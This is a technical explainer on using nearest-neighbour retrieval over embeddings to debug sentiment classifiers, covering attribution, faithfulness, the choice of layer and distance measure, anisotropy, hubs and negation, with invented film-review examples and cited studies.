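# Nearest-neighbour retrieval for debugging sentiment classifiers: what the neighbours explain and how to check

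## What neighbour retrieval is and what it is asked to explain

Nearest-neighbour retrieval is a way of inspecting a machine-learning model by looking up the stored examples that the model encodes most similarly to a given example. With a sentiment classifier, which labels texts as positive, negative or, in some versions, neutral, developers usually start from a text that the classifier mislabelled. They retrieve the closest training texts and read them to try to work out what went wrong.

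Take an invented case. A film site runs its classifier on this review:

> My brother warned me I'd be sitting through a dull, overlong mess. He owes me an apology. I could have watched another hour.

Any reader would call that positive. The classifier outputs "negative", with a probability of 0.91. The developer asks for the five nearest training reviews and gets this list, also invented:

| Training review | Stored label | Cosine similarity |
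|---|---|---|
| A dull, overlong mess. I want those two hours back. | negative | 0.97 |
| My sister warned me. I should have listened. | negative | 0.95 |
| Sat through all three hours so you don't have to. | negative | 0.94 |
| They owe everyone who bought a ticket an apology. | negative | 0.94 |
| Critics called it a mess. I loved every minute. | negative | 0.92 |

The last label is plainly a mistake. A developer would probably conclude either that the insult in the opening sentence outweighed everything after it or that training on the mislabelled review caused the error. Either could be true, but neither follows from the table. The reason lies in how the classifier gets from a text to a label.

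### From a text to a label

The classifier works in two stages. An encoder turns the text into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers), and a short final calculation turns the embedding into a label. The encoder in much of this research is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT splits the text into words and pieces of words, looks up a vector for each, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix information between positions, so that the vector for "mess" comes to depend on the words around it. The last internal layer, called the penultimate layer because only the output comes after it, produces the embedding *h*, a single vector for the whole text. In the smaller standard version of BERT, *h* has 768 numbers.

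For each label *c* the classifier then computes a raw score, the logit:

*z_c* = *w_c* · *h* + *b_c*

To compute each label's logit, the classifier multiplies every number in *h* by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. It predicts the label with the larger logit. With two labels, the probability depends only on the gap between the logits, since *p*(negative) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*z*_neg − *z*_pos)). A probability of 0.91 corresponds to a gap of about 2.3. The decision boundary is the set of points in the vector space where the gap is zero and the classifier switches from one label to the other.

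Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in both the encoder and the final step to reduce the error on labelled texts. The trained classifier can then run on a machine that holds none of the training reviews.

Neighbour retrieval is separate from all this. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review of the field, describes the usual routine. After training, the model computes a vector for every training text, and these vectors are stored. The model then computes the vector of the text in question, and a search finds the *k* closest stored vectors. Closeness can be measured by Euclidean distance, ‖*h* − *h_i*‖, which is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity, the measure in the table, is *h* · *h_i* / (‖*h*‖ ‖*h_i*‖) and depends only on the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are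 at right angles.

Nearest-neighbour retrieval is easily confused with *k*-nearest-neighbour classification, an old method in which the neighbours determine the prediction. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) defines that method as giving a new point the majority label of its *k* closest labelled points. The film site's classifier computed its prediction from *w*, *b* and *h* alone, not by majority vote, although all five neighbours have the same label as the prediction, "negative".

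### Three questions, one list

A developer reading the table may want to know which texts the model represents alike, which training texts led to this prediction, or which parts of this review decided the label. These questions are easy to confuse. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call the last two data attribution and feature attribution, and add a third kind for the model's internal parts. They argue that the methods share most of their mathematics. The methods differ in what they score, which is a training example in data attribution and a piece of the input in feature attribution.

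The table directly shows which texts are similar, given the layer and distance the developer chose. But the distances do not depend on the classifier's final step. Swapping the two weight vectors and the two constants would reverse every prediction and leave every neighbour list unchanged. In practice, the lists reflect the labels to some degree, because training also shapes the encoder and tends to move texts with different labels apart. This general tendency does not explain why the encoder placed a particular review where it did.

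Asking which training texts led to the prediction means asking what the classifier would have output if a given review had been absent from its training data. The direct way to find out is to remove the review, retrain, and compare the outputs. Since that takes one training run per review, researchers often use an influence function instead, which is a gradient-based estimate of how the prediction would change if one training example had more or less weight. This kind of work is called training data attribution. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) ranked training texts both by embedding similarity and by gradient-based methods, for BERT classifiers on two tasks, including SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences with positive or negative labels. They warn in a footnote that "there is no guarantee that similarity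 reflects 'influence' at all", and the two kinds of ranking correlated only modestly.

Removing a test example's nearest neighbours from the training set can leave its prediction unchanged. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) removed up to twenty nearest neighbours for each of 500 test images and retrained the image classifier each time. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at most 1% of the predicted labels changed. They suggest that the remaining images held enough information to learn the same thing. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, removing one image changed 21.2% of the labels and removing twenty changed 19.5%, so the changes are not strong evidence that the neighbours mattered. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no control run that retrains without removing anything, so some of those changes, perhaps most, may come from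 retraining itself.

A developer can test which words decided a label by editing the text and rerunning the classifier. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) describes the simplest version, in which a word's importance is the classifier's confidence in its label for the full text minus its confidence in that same label after the word is removed. A neighbour list contains no such score, so the developer has to guess which of the many features two reviews share made them neighbours, and whether that feature affected the classifier's final step.

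*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case in which that guess is hard. Some IMDB film reviews include a numerical rating in the text, such as "8/10", which is a spurious cue if the classifier is supposed to infer sentiment from prose. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and then altered the ratings in 100 test reviews. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions, and replacing it with ten minus its value flipped 34%, so the classifier relied on the ratings at least some of the time. The retrieved training reviews contained this cue, but picking it out took a further step. When the researchers took the most and least influential reviews by a gradient-based score and counted all their words equally, ratings were never among the five most frequent. They then ranked the training reviews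 by Euclidean similarity and fitted a small word-counting model to tell the most similar reviews from the least similar. With this method, a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words for 99% of the test reviews.

In the invented review, the three answers can all differ. The table shows that the model represents the review as similar to complaints about long, bad films. Suppose the label stays negative when the developer cuts "dull, overlong mess", but turns positive when "He owes me an apology" is changed to "He was wrong". Then the demand for an apology decided the label, and the top neighbour, which contains no such demand, is misleading. The table would have looked the same if the insult had decided the label. If the label also stays negative after the developer removes all five neighbours and retrains the model, because several hundred other angry reviews in the training data contain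 demands for apologies, then the neighbours are not the source of the error and only the fourth is a clue to it.

In real sentiment data, an answer to one of these questions often serves for another. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, explained BERT's predictions on 50 SST-2 sentences in two ways, by scoring the words in each sentence and by ranking training examples with influence functions. Training examples that contained a sentence's most important word tended to have more influence on its prediction. Deleting that word also changed the list of influential examples more than deleting a word of middling importance did, with 65% of the top examples staying on the list, against 84%. The two methods disagreed in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.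 There, training examples that contained the most important word did not have more influence, and the list changed most when the researchers deleted the word that counted most against the prediction. These influential examples are not nearest neighbours, and 50 sentences is a small sample. Still, the result may help to explain why people treat the questions as one in sentiment work, where a few strong words often determine the sentiment.

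### Faithfulness and plausibility

The developer's first explanation, that the insult in the review outweighed the rest, was convincing, but a convincing explanation is not necessarily correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard terms for this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

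They therefore argue that people should not judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not have needed the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct predictions, even though the highlighted words played no part in any prediction. Similarly, finding the mislabelled review in the table is useful whether or not the review affected the prediction.

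Jacovi and Goldberg also think a strict yes-or-no standard is hopeless, because any explanation simplifies and so will fail on some input. They want faithfulness judged by degree, and they allow that a method might be faithful enough for film-review sentiment but not for question answering. Before judging a neighbour list this way, we need to specify what it is supposed to be faithful to. The list is an exact record of distances, but it isn't guaranteed to explain the final linear step. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) build a system in which the neighbours do determine the prediction. They say that the neighbours then faithfully explain the new classifier, but not the network that supplied the embeddings.

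Even when the neighbours' vote decides the label, it doesn't show which words mattered. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) notes that the distance-based reasoning of such a classifier is easy to follow, but that it is hard to tell which features mattered most. Barceló and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that gives each image of a handwritten 4 or 9 the label of its single nearest neighbour. The neighbour of one test image is another 4, which fully accounts for the label but explains little about what makes the image a 4. To examine that, they computed the smallest change that would switch the label to 9, which was 13 of the 784 pixels.

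### From hospital records to text classifiers

The proposal to explain a neural network's predictions by their nearest neighbours dates from 1999, when Caruana and colleagues at UCLA made it for a small network that predicted whether pneumonia patients would die. As Keane and Kenny (2019) describe in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, the method takes the activations of the network's hidden units for a new patient, computes their Euclidean distance to the activations for every patient in the training data, and presents the nearest patients as the explanation. The table of film reviews comes from the same procedure, applied to a larger network. The 1999 paper reported no detailed results and no user trials.

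Later papers, including *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), usually credit Caruana and colleagues with the idea. Keane and Kenny think this overlooks a good deal of other work. At about the same time, a South Korean group was also pairing networks with retrieved cases, using weights on the input features where Caruana's group used hidden activations. An Irish group took up the theme in the mid-2000s. From 1,102 search results, Keane and Kenny identified 21 distinct systems that used case retrieval to explain a neural network. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped anyone understand the model.

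The method returned with deep learning. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) searched for neighbours at every layer of a network, and Wallace and colleagues applied the idea to text the same year, on six tasks including sentiment. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (Rajani, Krause and colleagues, 2020) applied neighbour search to BERT and the related model RoBERTa on natural language inference. It described the retrieved texts as the training examples "responsible for" a prediction, which is a claim about training and needs separate evidence. Speed was part of the method's appeal. Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimated in their comparison of attribution methods that influence functions over the top five layers of BERT would take about six days for the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, whereas similarity search takes about 0.2 seconds.

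*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys a wider practice that can also use neighbour lists. It defines a bug as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that lead to errors. Wrong labels and spurious cues both count. Debugging means both finding the bug and fixing it. Researchers show people explanations, collect their feedback, and use it to update the model, often by correcting the training data and retraining. Most of the 15 selected studies explained predictions by pointing to words in the input, and training examples were the next most common form of explanation. The survey advises against showing similar training examples to people without practice in reading them, partly because a 2009 experiment found that users understood keywords and rules more easily.

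Even an experienced developer still has to choose a repair, and the right choice depends on what the neighbours explain. For the invented review, the table points to correcting the fifth neighbour's label. That takes little effort and is worth doing anyway, but if the prediction stayed negative when all five neighbours were removed, correcting one of them will probably not change it. Adding training reviews in which somebody owes an apology and the film is good would be more likely to work, but the developer would only think of this after editing the review's text.

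## Choosing the vectors, the layer and the distance

The film-site developer's list depended on which model supplied the vectors, which layer they came from, how the search measured distance, and which reviews it could return. Depending on these settings, a search may mostly find reviews about the same subject or reviews with the same verdict. The developer needs to know which kind of similarity a setup measures before interpreting its results.

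### The classifier's own vectors or a separate encoder

The vectors can come from the classifier or from a separate sentence encoder, a general-purpose model that turns text into embeddings for search and comparison. A separate encoder is convenient because it doesn't need access to the classifier's layers, but this also means it would return the same neighbours if the film site replaced its classifier. Those neighbours can show what the training data contains, such as a cluster of mislabelled reviews, but not how the classifier represents that data.

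Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, measured how far different kinds of similarity agree. They fine-tuned seven language models on five text-generation tasks and scored training texts using the models' internal states, two separate encoders, word overlap and gradients. They then tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training texts another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Among methods from different families, only the separate encoders and the word-overlap methods predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy. The separate encoders therefore predicted word-overlap rankings better than rankings based on the models' internal states. Schoenegger and Roth note that results may differ for simpler classification tasks.

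Which texts an encoder places close together depends on its training. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to place paraphrases together, which won't necessarily place a question near its correct answer. Encoders also cut off texts beyond a maximum length. If a long review gives its verdict in the last paragraph, the verdict may be cut from the encoder's input but not the classifier's, or the reverse. Some current encoders take a written instruction along with the text. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) lists the instructions for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small open model, including one that mentions IMDB reviews and one for tweet sentiment that says only "Classify user passages". The wording affects the results, so two developers using the same encoder can get different neighbours.

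### Opposites and negation

General-purpose encoders often place "the subtitles work" close to "the subtitles do not work". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to the way encoders learn words from the text around them. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so they tend to get similar vectors.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tests whether encoders place a sentence closer to a similar sentence or to its own negation. The sentences came from pairs that people had rated for similarity, and a program negated the first sentence in each pair. When people had rated the two sentences as nearly equivalent, the original was closer to its partner in 77% of cases on average. When they had rated the two as only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time. The encoder BGE-large gave the headline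 "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.89 to a paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation.

Cao also used a harder test that mixes negation with antonyms. In an invented example, the encoder has to match "The plot is good" with "The plot is not bad" and reject both "The plot is bad" and "The plot is not good". Guessing gives 33%. Eight general-purpose encoders averaged 59%, while two older sentence encoders did no better than chance. A model built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, reached 82%, but two other encoders of that type scored below 59%, so a large, modern encoder won't necessarily do well on this test.

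Part of the difficulty is that people usually reverse an instruction with one word but replace most of its words when they restate it faithfully, as Frias (2026) points out in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. Of all the distinct words in a pair of sentences, about 72% appeared in both sentences for reversals and 6% for faithful restatements. In 13 of 18 tests on current encoders, every reversal scored higher than every restatement. Two sentences that were identical except that one said "withhold the study drug" and the other "administer the study drug" had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

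With word overlap held equal, the best two encoders did much better, scoring a restatement above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. Each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind, all short software or clinical instructions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Changed quantities caused more errors than negation. In a deployed system that Frias audited, sentences with an altered quantity scored higher than faithful rewordings in 84% of comparisons on one test set and 93% on another. If the same holds for reviews, a separate encoder could place a review ending in "2/10" beside one ending in "8/10".

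Instructing the encoder to focus on the verdict doesn't reliably help. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, instructed encoders to find arguments for or against a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments had the right topic but the wrong stance. Deleting the word that specified the stance, such as "attacking", changed the similarity to those wrong-stance arguments by only 0.036 on average. Fine-tuning reduced the wrong-stance share to 2%, but on another test set the share of arguments with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

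The embeddings may still contain the information despite these failures. Cao multiplied each number in an embedding by a weight proportional to e^(*a v_k*), where *v_k* is the average amount by which dimension *k* favours the paraphrase over the negation, and *a* controls how strongly the weights differ. With 200 training examples and no change to the encoders, this raised average accuracy on the harder test from 59% to 74%. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) reports a similar result in data from public deliberations, where about 20 directions in a frozen sentence embedding were enough to recover people's preferences. Ordinary cosine similarity gives those directions no special weight, but a sentiment classifier's final step can weight them heavily, so two texts with a cosine similarity near 1 may still get opposite labels.

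### Which layer and which token

For a fine-tuned classifier, the penultimate layer is the natural place to start, because its vector *h* is the only input to the final step. However, training has already pulled texts with the same label together in that layer, so a review misclassified as negative will tend to have negative neighbours, which may share little else with it.

Earlier layers keep more of the wording and general meaning. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three language models on a large benchmark of embedding tasks and found that some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task, with an average improvement of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) cites several earlier studies that also found the semantic signal was not always strongest at the end. But these comparisons measured how useful the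 vectors were for general tasks. Neighbours from a middle layer may look more sensible and still not reflect whatever the later layers did to cause the error. It therefore makes sense to compare neighbours from a middle layer with those from the penultimate layer. If the middle layer returns enthusiastic reviews and the penultimate layer returns complaints, the later layers are where to look for the cause of the error.

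A layer produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), but retrieval needs a single vector for the whole text. BERT classifiers usually use the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, sometimes after passing it through one small extra layer. GPT-style models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text, and GPT-style classifiers usually use that one. Mean pooling instead averages all the token vectors.

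To explain a classifier, the developer should use the vector that its final step takes as input. If a BERT classifier uses only the start marker's vector, the average of its token vectors plays no part in the prediction. Averaging the token vectors (mean pooling) also tends to emphasise overall vocabulary. In a 200-word review, a decisive five-word sentence supplies only about 2.5% of the vectors in the average, although the layers have already mixed some of its meaning into the others. With the last token's vector, the ending may have more effect, so two reviews could be close partly because both end in the same phrase or punctuation mark.

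### Euclidean distance, cosine or dot product

The three common measures differ in how they handle the length of a vector, which has nothing directly to do with the length of the text. For two vectors *a* and *b*,

‖*a* − *b*‖² = ‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖² − 2 *a* · *b*

If every vector has length 1, the right-hand side becomes 2 − 2 cos(*a*, *b*), and Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and the dot product all give the same neighbours in the same order. Many sentence encoders output vectors of length 1, so the choice of measure often makes no difference. A classifier's own vectors usually vary in length. Euclidean distance reflects this variation, but cosine similarity ignores it, even though rescaling *h* can change the classifier's confidence.

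The dot product favours longer vectors. Let *h* = (1, 1) and suppose the stored texts include an exact copy of it and another text at (5, 0). The copy scores 2 and the other text scores 5, so the search ranks a text at a 45-degree angle above an identical one. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 measures on 19 encoders and seven sets of sentence pairs. The dot product came last on vectors of unequal length, and its rank correlation with the reference similarity labels was 0.082 lower than that of cosine similarity. Euclidean distance trailed cosine similarity by at most 0.006 when averaged over each of two groups of encoders. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, also found the dot product poor at retrieving training examples of the predicted class.

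### Narrow cones and dominant dimensions

The top neighbour in the film-site table has a cosine similarity of 0.97, but how close that is depends on how similar two random reviews are under the same model. Many language models produce vectors that all point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. In Parupudi's tests, two random sentences encoded with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. By that standard, two texts with a similarity of 0.97 would be unusually far apart. Encoders trained for comparison spread texts out more. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports averages of 0.3 to 0.5 for Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT adapted for sentence comparison, and extremely high averages for the language model DeBERTa without fine-tuning, with either of two pooling methods.

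A few dimensions often cause most of the crowding. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, *a_i b_i* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), so a dimension with very large values can outweigh the rest. For example, the vectors (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 400/401, or about 0.998, but without the first dimension it is 0.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called these "rogue dimensions" and measured their effect on word vectors from four pretrained models. In BERT's eleventh layer, they removed the one dimension, out of 768, that contributed most to cosine similarity, then recomputed the similarities. The new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, so a largely different set of words counted as similar. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with punctuation and with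 a word's position in the text. They also set individual dimensions to zero and measured how the models' word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated similarity were not the ones that affected predictions most, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer.

A simple remedy is to standardise the vectors by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Another is to rank the values within each vector and compare the ranks, so a huge value counts only as the largest. In Parupudi's tests, the rank-based measure improved the correlation by 0.053 on the nine crowded encoders, where cosine similarity averaged only 0.324. On the ten well-spread encoders, no alternative helped noticeably.

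Parupudi's check for crowding measures the share of total variance in the most variable dimension. An encoder counts as crowded if that share is above 1%. An even split across 768 dimensions would put 0.13% in each, but GPT-2 has 41% in one. The check is worth running because the type of model doesn't reliably predict crowding. E5-Mistral is crowded even though it is an encoder trained for comparison, while multilingual BERT is well spread without such training.

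Removing dominant dimensions from a sentiment classifier's embeddings may remove information about sentiment. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on SST-2 and other tasks, then tried to predict the labels using only the most variable dimension of the embedding. The table shows SST-2 accuracy for three of the models.

| Model | Full classifier | One dimension |
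|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| BERT | 91.9% | 77.6% |
| RoBERTa | 94.4% | 63.9% |

For the GPT-2 classifier, neighbours that match mainly on that dimension may reflect the decision quite well, and shrinking it would hide what the developer is looking for. For the other two classifiers, a search that depended on it would leave out much of what the classifier uses. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise finds that the best degree of spread seems to vary with the task. It is safest to retrieve neighbours both with and without standardisation and to distrust any that appear in only one list.

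### Hubs and the number of neighbours

If a bland review appears in the neighbour lists of hundreds of unrelated texts, the developer learns very little about another text by finding that review among its neighbours. Such reviews are called hubs, and they are common when vectors have many dimensions. To find them, the developer can retrieve the *k* nearest neighbours of every stored text and count how many of those lists each text appears in. The average count is always *k*, so if a few texts appear in hundreds of lists, many others must appear in hardly any.

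Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, used skewness, which is 0 for a symmetrical distribution, to measure how lopsided these counts were. For four widely used encoders, it ranged from 6.6 to 11.5 on newsgroup posts but was only about 2 on news articles and Yahoo Answers questions. Some of the largest hubs in the newsgroup collection were empty. Of its 268 posts with no text or only spaces, ten each appeared in more than 100 lists of ten neighbours. A developer would probably spot an empty neighbour, but a short, generic review such as "It was fine" could also be a hub and would be harder to notice.

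Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data, where they are fairly close to everything. Nielsen and Hansen reduced them by reshaping each dimension to follow a normal distribution, scaling every vector to length 1, and then applying a measure called mutual proximity. This measure treats two texts as close only if each is near the other relative to its distances from the rest of the texts. On the newsgroup posts, these steps brought the skewness down to about 2 and cut the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier by 7% to 9%, but they hardly changed the errors on the other two collections. *HypRAG* (2026) replaced mean pooling with a method that keeps texts away from the centre, and the skewness on a set of 100,000 web passages fell to a quarter of its previous value.

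High dimension also makes the order of the neighbours less stable. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) shows that for random vectors with *m* independent dimensions, the spread of distances relative to their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, so it is 16 times smaller with 768 dimensions than with 3. The gap between the first and second neighbour also shrinks, so a tiny change to a vector can swap them. The paper used synthetic data, and the effect is probably milder in real embeddings because they have clusters and related dimensions.

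This is a reason not to rely on a single neighbour, which might be a hub, a mislabelled text or a text only slightly closer than the next one. A very long list eventually includes texts with little connection to the one in question, and its mix of labels approaches that of the whole collection. Five to ten is a reasonable number to read. The developer can also make a trivial edit to the review, such as removing a comma, and search again. Neighbours that disappear deserve little attention.

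### Which texts to store and what to show

To find possible causes in the training data, the developer has to search the version that the classifier learned from. Texts outside it cannot have shaped the classifier, but a search through labelled reviews held back from training may find others that the classifier gets wrong in the same way, which would suggest a general weakness. In either case, it helps to remove empty texts and merge duplicates, so that five copies of one review don't fill the list.

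Repeated boilerplate also needs attention. Schoenegger and Roth found that word-overlap searches often matched texts because they shared a prompt template. Reviews can have a similar problem if the site adds a standard heading or a "verified purchase" line.

The display should show the classifier's current prediction for each neighbour beside its stored label. If the classifier predicts "positive" for the mislabelled review in the invented table, it probably hasn't learned the mistake, so the wrong label is less likely to have caused the error being debugged. The display should also show the distance measure, the layer and the average similarity between random pairs. A similarity of 0.97 is a close match if that average is 0.40, but nearly meaningless if it is 0.96.

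### When the classifier is a prompted language model

Many developers now classify sentiment by sending a review to a large language model and asking whether it is positive or negative. If the model runs on another company's servers, the developer usually can't see its hidden states or search its training data. The developer then has to draw the neighbours from a reference set, such as a few thousand reviews that people have labelled, and compute the vectors with a separate encoder.

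Such a list doesn't show how the language model represents the review or which training texts influenced it. The encoder and the language model can also differ in what they get right. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), Qwen3-Embedding-8B averaged 90.1 on eight classification tasks and the prompted model Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.2. But the developer can run the language model on every neighbour and show its answers beside the human labels. If it also fails on four of the five nearest reviews, all of them sarcastic, sarcasm is worth testing as the cause. If it gets all five right, the error probably comes from something the encoder didn't capture.

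With an open-weight model, the developer can take the final-layer vector of the last token in the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. These vectors may all look alike because every prompt contains the same instructions, and in Parupudi's tests, nearly all the language models without embedding training already had crowded vectors. Subtracting the average vector is a sensible first step. If the prompt includes a few labelled example reviews, the developer can check whether one affects the answer by deleting it, without a neighbour search.

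The table matches the main setups to the questions they can serve.

| Vectors and stored texts | What neighbours tend to share | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder, training texts | Topic and wording | What does the training data contain on this subject, and are its labels right? |
| Separate encoder re-weighted for negation, training texts | Topic and, more often, the verdict | Which similar texts agree or disagree with this one? |
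| Classifier's middle layer, training texts | Wording and general meaning | Which texts does the classifier represent alike partway through? |
| Classifier's penultimate layer, training texts | Predicted label and whatever else the last layers keep | Which texts does the classifier represent alike just before it assigns a label? |
| Classifier's penultimate layer, held-back labelled texts | The same | Which other texts might it misjudge in the same way? |
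| Separate encoder, reference set with a prompted model's answers | Topic and wording | On which similar texts does the prompted model also fail? |

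## Why close texts can be decided for different reasons

Even in the penultimate layer, the classifier's final step and the distance measure use the vector *h* differently. Two texts can be close but have little in common that affects the label, and the classifier can give two texts the same label for different reasons.

### What counts towards distance and what counts towards the label

With two labels, the gap between the logits is

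*g*(*h*) = *z*_pos − *z*_neg = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *w* is the difference between the two labels' weight vectors and *b* the difference between their constants. The gap is above zero for texts that the classifier labels "positive", and about −2.3 for the misjudged film review.

For two texts with vectors *h* and *h′*, the constant cancels:

*g*(*h*) − *g*(*h′*) = *w* · (*h* − *h′*)

Only the part of the difference that runs along *w* counts here. Moving a vector at right angles to *w*, however far, changes neither the label nor the probability. Euclidean distance counts movement in every direction. By Pythagoras' theorem,

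‖*h* − *h′*‖² = (*w* · (*h* − *h′*))² / ‖*w*‖² + ‖*r*‖²

where *r* is what remains of *h* − *h′* after removing the part along *w*. The first term covers the one direction that affects the output, and the second covers the other 767. If two reviews differed equally in all 768 directions, the first term would make up 0.13% of the squared distance. Training usually raises that share, but the distance formula itself gives *w* no special weight.

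The same algebra gives neighbours one firm guarantee. The part of a difference that runs along *w* can't be longer than the whole difference, so the gaps of two texts differ by at most ‖*w*‖ times the distance between them. If

‖*h* − *h′*‖ < |*g*(*h*)| / ‖*w*‖

then the gap can't change sign on the way from *h* to *h′*, and the classifier must give both texts the same label. The right-hand side is the distance from *h* to the decision boundary. Suppose ‖*w*‖ is 0.5 in the film site's classifier. The misjudged review then lies 2.3 / 0.5 = 4.6 from the boundary, and the classifier labels every text within 4.6 of it "negative". A neighbour at distance 2 must have a gap between −3.3 and −1.3, which means a probability between 0.79 and 0.96.

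This guarantee covers the label the classifier outputs, which may differ from the stored label, as when a review is mislabelled but the classifier gets it right. For a text close to the boundary, the guaranteed radius may be too small to contain any stored text. Cosine similarity offers no such guarantee unless *b* is zero. For example, with *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = −1, the vectors (3, 0) and (0.5, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, but their gaps are 2 and −0.5, so the classifier gives them opposite labels.

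### The same label by different routes

If the encoder gives "excellent" and "not bad at all" exactly the same vector, they are as close as neighbours can be, and the final step must give both the same label with the same probability. The reasons for that label still differ, because cutting "not" from the second text would probably turn it negative, while the first text has no word that works this way. The shared vector doesn't show which words in each text produced it.

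In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave models template reviews containing positive or negative adjectives and looked for a single direction in the internal vectors that separated the two kinds. Five methods gave similar directions. The researchers then compared the positions of 27 negated words along the direction in GPT-2 small, after the first layer and after the tenth. Depending on the method, 78% to 100% of the words had switched sides. For example, "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" started out negative and became positive as the layers processed its context. A word like "excellent" needs no such reversal, so a negated insult and a plain compliment can end up at similar positions after quite different processing.

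This matters for the film review because its opening insult is part of the brother's warning, which the next sentence contradicts. If the classifier failed to account for that contradiction, the error arose somewhere in the encoder. A neighbour with a sincere insult would be just as close whether this happened or something else in the review moved the vector to the negative side.

### How much of the distance concerns sentiment

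The direction that Tigges and colleagues found affects the model's output as well as correlating with sentiment. They paired phrases of opposite sentiment from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2, and ran the language model Pythia-1.4B on one phrase of each pair. In a single layer, they replaced only the vectors' values along the sentiment direction with those from the other phrase. With their best method, this flipped the output for 53.5% of 460 pairs, compared with 12% to 17% for the simpler methods and 0.6% for a random direction. In a separate test on the same dataset, removing the direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 76%. Removing it only at commas reduced that accuracy by 36%, because the model had stored sentiment from earlier words there.

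One direction therefore determines much of the sentiment classification in these models, though evidently not all of it. The distance between two texts' vectors also includes their differences in every other direction. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the other directions contribute, using texts that held nearly everything but sentiment constant. GPT-4o wrote 3,536 short texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each event had a good and a bad outcome, and each outcome appeared in eight versions, four for different tones and four for different audiences. For every version, the researchers subtracted the negative text's vector from the positive one's in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

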